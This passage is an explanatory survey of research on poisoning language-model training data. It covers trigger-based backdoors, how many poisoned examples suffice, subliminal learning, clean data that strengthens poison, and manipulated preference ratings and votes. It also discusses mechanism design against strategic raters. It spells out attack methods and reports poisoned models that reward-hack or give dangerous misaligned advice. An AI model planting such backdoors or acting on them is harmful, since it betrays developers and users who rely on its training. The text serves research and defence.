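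where $T$ stands for the trigger. Training on a text labelled positive raises the trigger's weight by an amount proportional to $x_T(1-p)$. If the text does not contain the trigger, $x_T$ is zero and the weight stays where it was. A hundred thousand clean reviews that never mention James Bond would thus leave his weight untouched.

The factor $1-p$ makes some poisoned examples far more effective than others. A hostile review that the model gives a 2% probability of being positive raises the weight in proportion to 0.98 if the poisoner labels it positive. A friendly review with $p = 0.95$ raises it in proportion to 0.05, about a twentieth as much. But the friendly review is correctly labeled, so a person checking the data would find nothing wrong with it. Wan and colleagues found that poison with only correct labels could also work.

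The formula also suggests that the share of poisoned examples matters again if honest contributors use the trigger, because their examples push its weight back down. A nonsense phrase would therefore be a better trigger in a medical dataset than the name of a common drug.

In a real language model, words don't each have their own separate weight, and clean examples can change the parts of the model that respond to the trigger. But poisoning has less to add, because the model already contains most of what a backdoor needs. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a trigger causes a switch to another language. They examined attention heads, the components through which one part of a text influences how the model processes another. Of the ten heads that responded most to the trigger, between three and six were also among the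 ten most involved in choosing the output language, so poisoning had connected the trigger to components the model already used. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a small group of heads in backdoored models gives the trigger far more weight than other words.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) mathematically analyzes a very small network that sorts inputs into two classes. Let $\pi$ be the share of one class that the poisoner corrupts, and let the trigger's strength be how far it moves an input from its normal position. As $\pi$ shrinks, the strength needed for a given success rate grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the network can only reweight fixed features, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if it can also learn new features, as modern networks do. With feature learning, cutting the share of poison to a hundredth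 therefore requires a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times. The loss of accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to $\pi^2$, so it is negligible when $\pi$ is small.

This helps explain why a tiny share of poison can work and why accuracy tests miss it. In this theory, a trigger of fixed strength still becomes less effective as the share of poisoned examples falls, but in experiments on language models, the share has hardly mattered.

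### A nearly constant number

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in both pre-training and fine-tuning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

For pre-training, they built models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models received more text, as is usual, so the largest trained on more than twenty times as much as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each of these documents contained normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They trained 72 models in all, three for each combination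 of settings.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They estimated that a rise of 50 after the trigger indicates noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing model, Pythia, which has 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% of the data. The attack succeeded about equally often in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, however much clean text they had trained on in between. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment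 of the weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the situation of a contributor. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests but comply when three words of mock Latin followed. As they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples barely moved. They fitted a formula to the results, with $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of size $n$:

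$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^m}$$

As $m$ grows, the exponent $0.86^m$ shrinks towards zero, so the size of the dataset matters less and less. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in one of 100,000, although the share of poison has fallen from 3% to 0.03%. The formula is only a summary of these runs, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well. It can't give a success rate above 86%, but one of their models with 100 poisoned examples complied with 96% of harmful requests.

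The researchers repeated the work on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model answer in German at least 80% of the time when the trigger appeared, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. (Their formula for this case gives 32 to 37, perhaps because they rounded its constants.) GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to comply with harmful requests. They couldn't find out why, since OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

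If one of the fifty specialists who write a hundred examples each is a saboteur, his hundred examples are more than GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn the German backdoor. If the developer hired another 950 specialists to dilute his examples, his share would fall from 2% to 0.1%, but these results suggest his backdoor would work about as well as before.

The backdoor in Llama did not show up as a loss of ability either. Souly and colleagues gave 100 easy science questions to the original model, which answered 95% correctly. A version fine-tuned without poison scored 50%, and a version fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 scored 75%. Both fine-tuned versions had become worse at picking a letter from a list, since nothing in the fine-tuning data had that format. A developer comparing the two on this test would have preferred the poisoned one. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a collection of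 tests for poisoning, poisoned models scored within one point of the originals on three standard benchmarks.

These experiments planted simple behaviours. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the pre-training study with two British institutes, describes its result as one about simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues could not say whether complicated behaviours need more examples, or whether backdoors planted in pre-training would survive the full training of a commercial model. They note that adversaries might infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied attacks through the open web. The 50 to 90 poisoned examples must reach the training set, so a poisoner has to submit more if the developer finds and removes some.

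### Why the count varies

"Near-constant" means constant as the clean data grows. From one experiment to another, the necessary number ranges from about ten to about a thousand.

*PoisonForge* used 10 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to train models to mention a chosen entity in one kind of writing task. The success rate averaged 38.8% across twelve models and sixteen versions of the attack, and in eleven of the models at least one version exceeded 70%. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the backdoor worked 31% of the time with 15 poisoned examples and 94% with 24, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 95%. Between those two counts, success depended heavily on which examples were randomly selected. Some selections of 22 planted an effective backdoor and others did not.

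Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed far more poisoned examples in *SilentCall*. They trained an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, to add a harmful command to the correct one whenever the trigger was present. In 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and they counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples again made little difference, since even datasets that were nearly half poison failed when the count was too low. Perhaps the count was higher because the behaviour was more complicated, but their model was also smaller than Llama and their standard of success was stricter.

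The developer's settings matter as well, above all the learning rate, which determines how far each batch moves the weights. Souly and colleagues found that, in a dataset of 1,000, raising the learning rate sixteenfold lowered the number of poisoned examples needed to attack GPT-3.5-turbo from 90 to 20. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compared 36 pairs of models, with 50 or 100 poisoned examples in each model's training data. Both models in a pair had the same poison, but one was trained at twice the learning rate of the other. Sixteen of the 36 attacks reached a success rate of 60% at the higher rate, and none did at the lower rate. A contributor usually doesn't know the learning rate, so he can't be sure how many poisoned examples he needs.

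The order of the training data also has some effect. Souly and colleagues found that poison worked best when they spread it evenly through training. When they put it all at the end, 100 examples were enough but 20 were not, although 20 had been enough at the beginning. They have no good explanation for this.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In the experiments described so far, a careful enough reader could see the bad behaviour in the poisoned examples. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that has no visible connection with the trait, so reading the examples would not reveal it.

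*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that largely follows earlier work by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

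The teacher's trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. According to Cloud and colleagues, the trait transfers only if the teacher and student start from the same model. This is probably because the small weight changes that train the student to reproduce those numbers then also move it toward the trait. A contributor could therefore use this method only if he knew which pre-trained model the developer was adapting and had a copy of it, which would not be hard if the model were openly available.

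Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In one experiment, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when they tested the student with the same opening instruction as in training, but only to 12.9% without it. The effect was strongest at certain sizes of LoRA add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they attribute it to LoRA. Clarke disputes that explanation. In nine runs that trained all the weights, his students picked up the teacher's trait every time, though six later lost it.

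### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) added a trigger to subliminal learning and found that clean data could make the poison stronger. The title refers to the belief that diluting a remedy strengthens it, which they point out is false of medicines.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 poisoned examples, none of which contained a German word. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German, even when asked to tell Michael a story. The researchers then added lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none. With 100,000 of these clean lists in the mixture, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still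 answered everyone else in English.

A larger dataset also means more training steps, but the extra steps alone don't explain the German replies. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones produced at most 4%. When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, German replies peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and fell to zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned. In a second set of runs the peak was lower and came at 35%, so its exact position is uncertain.

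The effect does not depend on subliminal learning. Another experiment used bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* of 1838. The poisoned examples asked for a bird on behalf of Michael and gave a name no longer in use. The clean examples used other people's names and gave bird names from the same book that are still in use. Fine-tuning on the obsolete names can make a model talk like someone from the nineteenth century, for instance about politics or medicine. With 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B did so in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. With 20,000 clean examples added, it did so in 71.9%. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgements were lenient. When a person read 220 answers that it had marked as nineteenth-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. The true figures are therefore probably lower, but leniency alone would not produce the rise.

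Their third experiment dealt with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed reward hacking, which means satisfying a scoring rule while defeating its purpose. For example, when asked for a definition with a high proportion of technical terms, the assistant just listed technical terms. Each poisoned example began with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading. Developers sometimes use such instructions in the hope that the model will misbehave only when asked to. The clean examples paired an ordinary instruction to be helpful with the original model's honest answers to similar tasks.

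After the model was trained on reward hacking alone, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the grading instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before any training. When only 20% of a dataset of the same size was poisoned, the rate was 15.7% with the grading instruction but stayed at 4.5% with the ordinary one. In one misaligned answer, the model told a user whose young niece or nephew might have swallowed a button battery just to wait. Clarke and colleagues reported each model at its worst point in training, which inflates the rates a little. The rise is modest compared with the German and bird-name results, but this dataset was also much smaller, with 970 examples.

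All three experiments had a trigger that appeared only in the poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, German replies fell to zero in all nine settings they tried.

The poison also worked only when the clean data resembled it. Replacing all the clean number lists with general questions and answers eliminated the German replies, while replacing half only weakened the effect. In the reward-hacking experiment, misalignment rose to 9.7% when the clean data was general instruction data, but did not rise when it was school mathematics problems.

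The effect also depended on the number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to answer in German at about 500 poisoned lists, while 400 had no effect. Google's Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. Clean data was necessary only between those extremes, and the range differed from model to model. The minimum number of poisoned lists also seemed to depend on the batch size, as the backdoor tended to fail when batches averaged well under one poisoned example.

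These results come from two small language models and a tiny image classifier, using poison that the researchers designed. The researchers found no such effect with one dataset of risky financial advice, because the poisoned examples were already enough to make the model misbehave.

### The regression behind it

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the student could associate the German trait with either. The task is much more prominent in the text than a single name, so the student mostly associates the trait with the task. It then doesn't show the trait in conversation, where nobody asks it to continue a list. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so only the name reliably predicts the trait.

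A small example with numbers makes this precise. Give the task feature the value 1 when it is present and the trigger feature the value 0.3, since the name is less prominent. Let $y$ be the amount of the trait, 1 in a poisoned example and 0 in a clean one. Ridge regression chooses a weight $b_1$ for the task and $b_2$ for the trigger so as to minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - b_1u_i - b_2v_i)^2 + b_1^2 + b_2^2$$

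where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the task and trigger values of example $i$. The first part is the squared error. The last two terms are a penalty on large weights, which here has a strength of 1 and represents the tendency of fine-tuning to stay close to the original model.

With 100 poisoned examples and no clean ones, attributing the whole trait to the task requires $b_1 = 1$, for a penalty of 1, while attributing it to the trigger requires $b_2 = 1/0.3 = 3.33$, for a penalty of 11.1. The regression therefore attributes most of the trait to the task, and the exact solution is $b_1 = 0.909$ and $b_2 = 0.273$. An ordinary conversation with Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the predicted trait is $0.3 \times 0.273 = 0.08$.

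Now add 900 clean examples. If $b_1$ stayed at 0.909, the regression would wrongly predict the trait in every one of them. Setting the derivatives of the sum to zero gives two equations:

$$1001\,b_1 + 30\,b_2 = 100, \qquad 30\,b_1 + 10\,b_2 = 30$$

The solution is $b_1 = 0.011$ and $b_2 = 2.967$. With the same poisoned examples, the predicted trait level from the trigger alone is now $0.3 \times 2.967 = 0.89$.

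The general formula that Clarke and colleagues derive gives the same answers. For $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that the trigger alone predicts is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $a$ is the penalty for explaining the trait by the task (1 in the example), and $c$ is the penalty for explaining it by the trigger (11.1 in the example). $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. With $q = 1$ and 100 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.08 without clean data and 0.89 with 900 clean examples, as before. The table adds a few other amounts and shows what the regression predicts for the task without the trigger.

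| Clean examples added | Trait predicted by the trigger alone | Trait predicted by the task alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 900 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 90,000 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

However much clean data the developer adds, $L$ cannot exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which is 0.90 for 100 poisoned examples and 0.47 for 10. This matches the finding that too few poisoned examples have no effect in any mixture of clean and poisoned data. If the clean data is unrelated, $q$ is zero and adding more of it does not change $L$.

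Clarke and colleagues also looked for signs of this inside the student. They measured how far its internal state had shifted towards German from the original model's. On their scale, telling the original model to answer in German produced a shift of 736. A student trained only on poisoned lists shifted by about 100 for Michael and 51 for other names. A student trained on the mixture shifted by 600 for Michael and hardly at all for other names. The first student had learned a slight tendency towards German from the poison, but it was too small to show in its answers and only weakly connected with the name.

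The regression leaves some results unexplained. It predicts that poison alone never works, yet 50,000 poisoned lists alone were enough for Gemma. It also predicts that more examples of both kinds always strengthen the backdoor, but this did not hold when the teacher's hidden trait was misalignment. A student trained on about 4,700 poisoned and 95,300 clean lists gave misaligned answers to Michael 70% of the time, compared with 26% for one trained on 150,000 of each. The regression also has no batches, so it can't explain the clear effect of batch size.

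### When clean data dilutes and when it does not

Souly and colleagues found that more clean data made almost no difference, while Clarke and colleagues found that it made a large one. The results are compatible because only the number of poisoned examples matters once the data contains enough of the contrast that a backdoor needs. The datasets of Souly and colleagues already contained that contrast. For every harmful request with the trigger and a harmful answer, they gave Llama a harmful request with no trigger and a refusal. In the German experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, all the clean data was ordinary questions with English answers, the same kind of task as the poison. This corresponds to the bottom rows of the table, where going from 900 clean examples to 90,000 raises the prediction only from 0.89 to 0.90.

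The column for the task alone explains a result from Pallakonda and colleagues that at first looks different. Their agent learned the harmful command even when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, but it then often issued the command without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors appeared in no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 met that threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues tested the agent on the same sort of task as in training, so the test exposed any misbehaviour the agent had wrongly linked to the task. Clarke and colleagues tested their number-list students in conversation, where such misbehaviour did not show.

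In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean data hid a backdoor and extended it to other digits. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. Without clean images of those digits, the network also classified 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, which anyone would notice. It classified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, and they had never poisoned those digits. After they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the errors on unpatched digits almost vanished, but the network classified 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7.

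Clean data dilutes poison when no feature distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of subliminal learning without a trigger, in which the trait almost disappeared once a quarter of the data came from a teacher model without it. Very large amounts of clean data also weakened the German backdoor when there were 500 poisoned lists, but not when there were 1,500.

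In a domain project, honest contributors usually work on the same task and in the same format as the poisoner, so their examples provide a very good contrast with the poisoned ones. The trigger could be anything that appears only in the poisoner's submissions, such as a template, a turn of phrase or the name of a clinic. A developer who fine-tunes a test model on those submissions alone may find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by combining them with everyone else's.

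## What happens when contributors misreport their preferences to steer the model?

Contributors who plant backdoors usually write their own examples, while raters can only choose between answers, usually written by a model. Raters can still steer the model being trained, because training generalizes from their choices to answers they never saw.

### How a choice between two answers moves a model

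For a prompt with two answers, A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula uses the current scores to give the probability $p$ that A is preferred. Training widens the gap between the scores in proportion to $1-p$ if a rater marks A as better, and narrows it in proportion to $p$ if the rater marks B. When $p$ is 0.9, a mark for A widens the gap by 0.1 units and a mark for B narrows it by 0.9, so a rating that contradicts what the model has learned has nine times the effect of one that confirms it.

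These pushes balance when $p$ equals the share of marks for A. If 90 of 100 raters mark A, the gap settles at $\ln(90/10)$, or 2.2 points. If ten of those 90 lie and mark B, it settles at $\ln(80/20)$, or 1.4. If the ten had abstained instead, it would have settled at $\ln(80/10)$, or 2.1, so lying moves the gap about seven times as far as abstaining.

DPO has no separate reward model but uses the same formula, scoring an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses a simplified version of DPO. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference data.) In this version, flipping one rating changes the training signal by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far, because the flip removes a push of $1-p$ and adds an opposite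 push of $p$, which always add up to 1, as in the sums above. An attacker can therefore calculate in advance which few ratings to flip.

Most pairs get only one rating, so the reward model has to generalise from features that many answers share. If a rater keeps choosing answers that mention a certain drug, the model learns to score answers highly whenever they mention it. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), experimenters added pairs in which an answer that mentioned a chosen entity was marked as better than a bad answer. The resulting reward model also preferred answers that mentioned the entity to the good ones that people had originally chosen, although the training data didn't include that comparison.

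### Poisoned ratings in experiments

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, training each with DPO on partly poisoned ratings. One attack tried to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. In 3% of a public set of ratings, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini work the chosen name or topic into the preferred answer and added the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompt. They then measured how much more often the poisoned model mentioned that name or topic than a model trained on clean ratings did.

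Averaged over the four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b. It also varied widely by target within one model, Llama-3-8b, which gained 86 points for Trump and 6 for Tesla. Without the trigger, all but one of the models stayed within three points of their clean counterparts.

This attacker can rewrite answers, which most raters can't. In the other attack, which is closer to what raters can do, Fu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of another public dataset, about 3,100 pairs, and added the trigger to those prompts. When the trigger was present, the models' helpfulness fell by 21% to 58%, but their honesty fell by at most 12%. A rater who can't edit prompts would need a trigger that some of them already contain, such as the name of a drug.

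Common phrases make poor triggers. Llama-3-8b's mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points with "What do you think?" and 7 with "please", but by 97 with "SUDO". Models also generalised to triggers similar to those in their training data. In one experiment, the researchers dated every prompt, using 2022 and 2023 for the clean pairs and 2024 and 2025 for the poisoned ones. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For 2026 and 2027, which were absent from training, it was 28 and 32.

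Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01% to 5% and found that mentions grew roughly exponentially. By their fitted lines, each extra percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by 1.8 to 6.2, depending on the model and name. The lines don't hold everywhere, since the one for Trump in Llama-3-8b gives a frequency of about 190% at 3% poison. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the share and number of poisoned pairs rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

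Later work is mixed on how much poisoned data a malicious rater needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new pairs may need a great many. But *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a method for replacing a set of malicious ratings with one that produces the same reward model with fewer flipped labels.

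A model can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make models speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up. The preference the models learned from the training pairs carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. DPO only needs to make one answer more probable relative to another. Suppose the poisoned answer starts with a probability of one in a billion and its rival with one in ten million. If training raises the poisoned answer to one in a million, the model now prefers it but will still almost never write it.

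### Votes from ordinary users

A chatbot's users can vote on its answers but can't write them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows a way around this limit. An attacker invents an animal called a wag, tells the model to flip a coin and reply either that wags live in the African jungle or that no such species exists, then votes for the reply he wants. The coin flip matters because the attacker can't vote for an answer the model never gives, and voting for one it always gives teaches it little.

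The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. They mostly used KTO, a method that trains on single votes instead of pairs. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had also put the question "What is a Wag?" at the end of each prompt. In an experiment with false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. With only 100 hostile votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%, so clean votes weakened the attack no more than clean examples weaken a backdoor.

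The attack was much weaker on open questions. When asked what a wag is without being offered two options, the model usually went back to its earlier answer. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were hostile, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Programming was the exception, since with the usual 200 hostile votes, 60% of the programs the model wrote switched off a security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a behavior the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact.

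They also say the attack works comparably under DPO, but their figures are 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions, far below the KTO results. A developer who looked at the votes would soon notice hundreds of requests to flip a coin. The experiments used open models, so they can't show whether such votes would get past a commercial developer's safeguards.

People may vote for bad answers without intending to attack the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. The user may simply have been pleased to get what he asked for, but training on his praise would still encourage the model to break those rules again.

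### Raters who exaggerate

A strategic contributor, who submits whatever best serves their own interests, may want only a small change in the model. Suppose five raters say how cautious a medical model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5. If the rater who wants 8 reports 10, the mean rises to 5.4, closer to what that rater wants. The median, or middle value, stays at 5.

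If four raters report 2, 4, 5 and 6, a fifth who wants a result above 5 can't raise the median by misreporting. Any report above 5 leaves the median at 5, and a report of 3 lowers it to 4, further from what he wants. Similarly, the rater at 2 can't lower the median, and the rater at 5 already has the result he wants. The median is strategyproof, meaning that honest reporting is best for each contributor whatever the others do, provided each has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it. Hao and Duan trace the general result to Hervé Moulin's 1980 work.

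The median gives every account equal weight, so it offers no protection against false identities. If the rater who wants 8 opens four more accounts and reports 8 from each, the median of the nine reports is 8.

Taking the median of raters' reports loses much of its protection against misreporting when answers differ in more than one respect. Suppose a developer must choose between a thorough answer and a plain one. It asks three raters how much they value each quality, takes the median for each, and picks the answer whose quality has the higher median.

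| | Thoroughness | Plainness | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | thorough answer |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | plain answer |
| Cara | 4 | 5 | plain answer |
| Median | 2 | 3 | plain answer wins |

If Ann reports 4 for thoroughness instead of 2, the median for thoroughness rises to 4 and the thorough answer wins, against the wishes of the other two. On the single scale, the rater in the middle had no reason to lie because the outcome was exactly what he wanted. Ann is in the middle for thoroughness, but she cares about which answer wins, not whether the median matches her own number, and the winner depends on both medians.

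### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem in general. In their model, $k$ raters each compare $n$ pairs of answers. An answer $a$ has $d$ measurable features, which form a list $\phi(a)$, and rater $i$ gives each feature a weight in a list $\theta_i$. The answer's value to him is the weighted sum

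$$r_i(a) = \theta_{i,1}\phi_1(a) + \dots + \theta_{i,d}\phi_d(a)$$

The developer wants the model whose answers have the highest average value to all the raters. To find it, the developer estimates each rater's preference weights from his choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater can therefore lie about his preferences by choosing as someone with different weights would.

Raters can gain by lying to a method that maximises this average. In one of the paper's examples, one rater, David, values only detail, and another, Erin, values only plain language. Answer A has half a unit of each quality. Answer B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no plain language. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so A wins and David gets 0.5. If David instead rates as if he disliked plain language as much as he likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to him.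 A's total falls to Erin's 0.5, while B's stays at 0.75. B wins, so David gets 0.75 and Erin gets nothing. A similar lie defeats a method that tries to protect whichever rater is worst off.

A single contributor who misreports his preferences can do a lot of damage. Suppose everyone but David wants accurate answers, and David slightly prefers an inaccurate one that is full of bullet points. Nobody, including David, cares about bullet points, but if he rates answers as though he cared about nothing else, the inaccurate one can win. The others then lose almost everything they wanted, for a tiny gain to him.

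Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that a strategyproof method can be just as bad. In the worst case, its result is worth at most $1/k$ of the best possible one, however many ratings the developer collects. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. According to the theorem, if there are three or more options and no voter can ever gain by lying, the voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two particular options. A strategyproof training method would amount to such a rule, with answers as the options.

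Suppose the method always follows one rater, David, who values answer 1 at 1 and answer 2 at just under 1. Everyone else values answer 2 at 1 and answer 1 at almost nothing. The method picks answer 1, with a total value of about 1, even though answer 2 has a total value of nearly $k$, the number of raters. With fifty raters, the chosen answer is worth about a fiftieth as much as the best one. If the method instead considers only two particular answers, the raters may dislike both. Choosing at random among such methods doesn't help either.

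The proof uses preferences arranged to make the method fail, and it gives no estimate for an ordinary group. If specialists agree on nearly everything, following any one of them does little harm. The proof also covers only methods without payments.

### A median for many features

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's answers independently. Ann's trick then fails, because every rater in her example gives both qualities a positive weight, so the developer would make the answer both thorough and plain. Only the sign of each median matters, since the developer turns a feature up if its median is positive and down if its median is negative. When the median is negative, a rater who wants more of the feature can't make the median positive by exaggerating, because his own number is already positive.

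The Pessimistic Median of MLEs starts with maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs). The developer estimates each rater's weights from that rater's choices and works out a range of plausible values around each estimate. For every combination of values within those ranges, the developer takes the median weight for each feature across the raters. The developer then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable combination.

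The method is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimation error can flip the sign of a median that is close to zero, and a rater can sometimes gain from this by lying. The most a rater can gain shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so quadrupling the number of ratings from each person halves it. This limit also requires the rater's comparisons to be varied enough to provide information about every model that the rater's lies might produce.

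If the raters are honest, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out constants and a measure of how well the comparisons cover the best model. The left-hand term is the price of using a median instead of a mean, and it falls as the number of raters grows. The other term is estimation error, which grows with the number of raters unless each of them also does more work. To halve both terms, the developer would need four times as many raters, each making 64 times as many comparisons. This is an upper limit, so the method may need far less in practice, but the paper offers proofs and no experiments.

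The theory makes assumptions that are hard to meet with a language model. It assumes that developers can adjust each feature of an answer separately, but they can't, because a thorough answer is usually longer and a cautious one is often less direct. It also requires a known list of features whose values add up, and more complicated preferences are left to later work.

### Charging groups for their influence

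*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses payments instead. In its setup, several groups, such as hospitals in one city, share the cost of a single fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that expresses its preferences. The developer trains the model to maximise the groups' total satisfaction, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

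They prove that without payments, honesty is almost never a group's best choice. If a group prefers some answers to others but sees at least some value in all of them, it can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite.

Their remedy is a mechanism, a rule announced in advance that turns reports into a trained model and a set of payments. Each group pays for the loss it causes the others, a principle that economists know as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, value three possible models as follows, in thousands of dollars. (The figures are invented, and they leave out the penalty for changing the model.)

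| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 8 |

The developer trains Y. Without North, it would have trained Z, which is worth 8 to South, while Y is worth 6. North pays the difference of 2 and has a net gain of 5. If North claims that X is worth 20, the developer trains X. North then gets its favourite model, worth 10, but must pay South's loss of 8, so its net gain is only 2. A group's report affects what it pays only by changing which model the developer trains. Its net gain is highest when the developer trains the model with the highest total of its own true value and the values the others report, so honesty is its best choice whatever the others report.

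The proof assumes that the developer knows the reported preferences exactly. If errors shift the reward model's scores by at most $\varepsilon$, a group of $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by lying, which may be too little to justify the effort of working out a good lie.

Computing the payments is a larger difficulty. To know what would have happened without each group, the developer has to train one extra model per group, so ten hospitals require eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The developer can stop the extra runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but may leave it owing money to a group. Or it can use versions saved during the main run, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer strictly guarantees that honesty is optimal.

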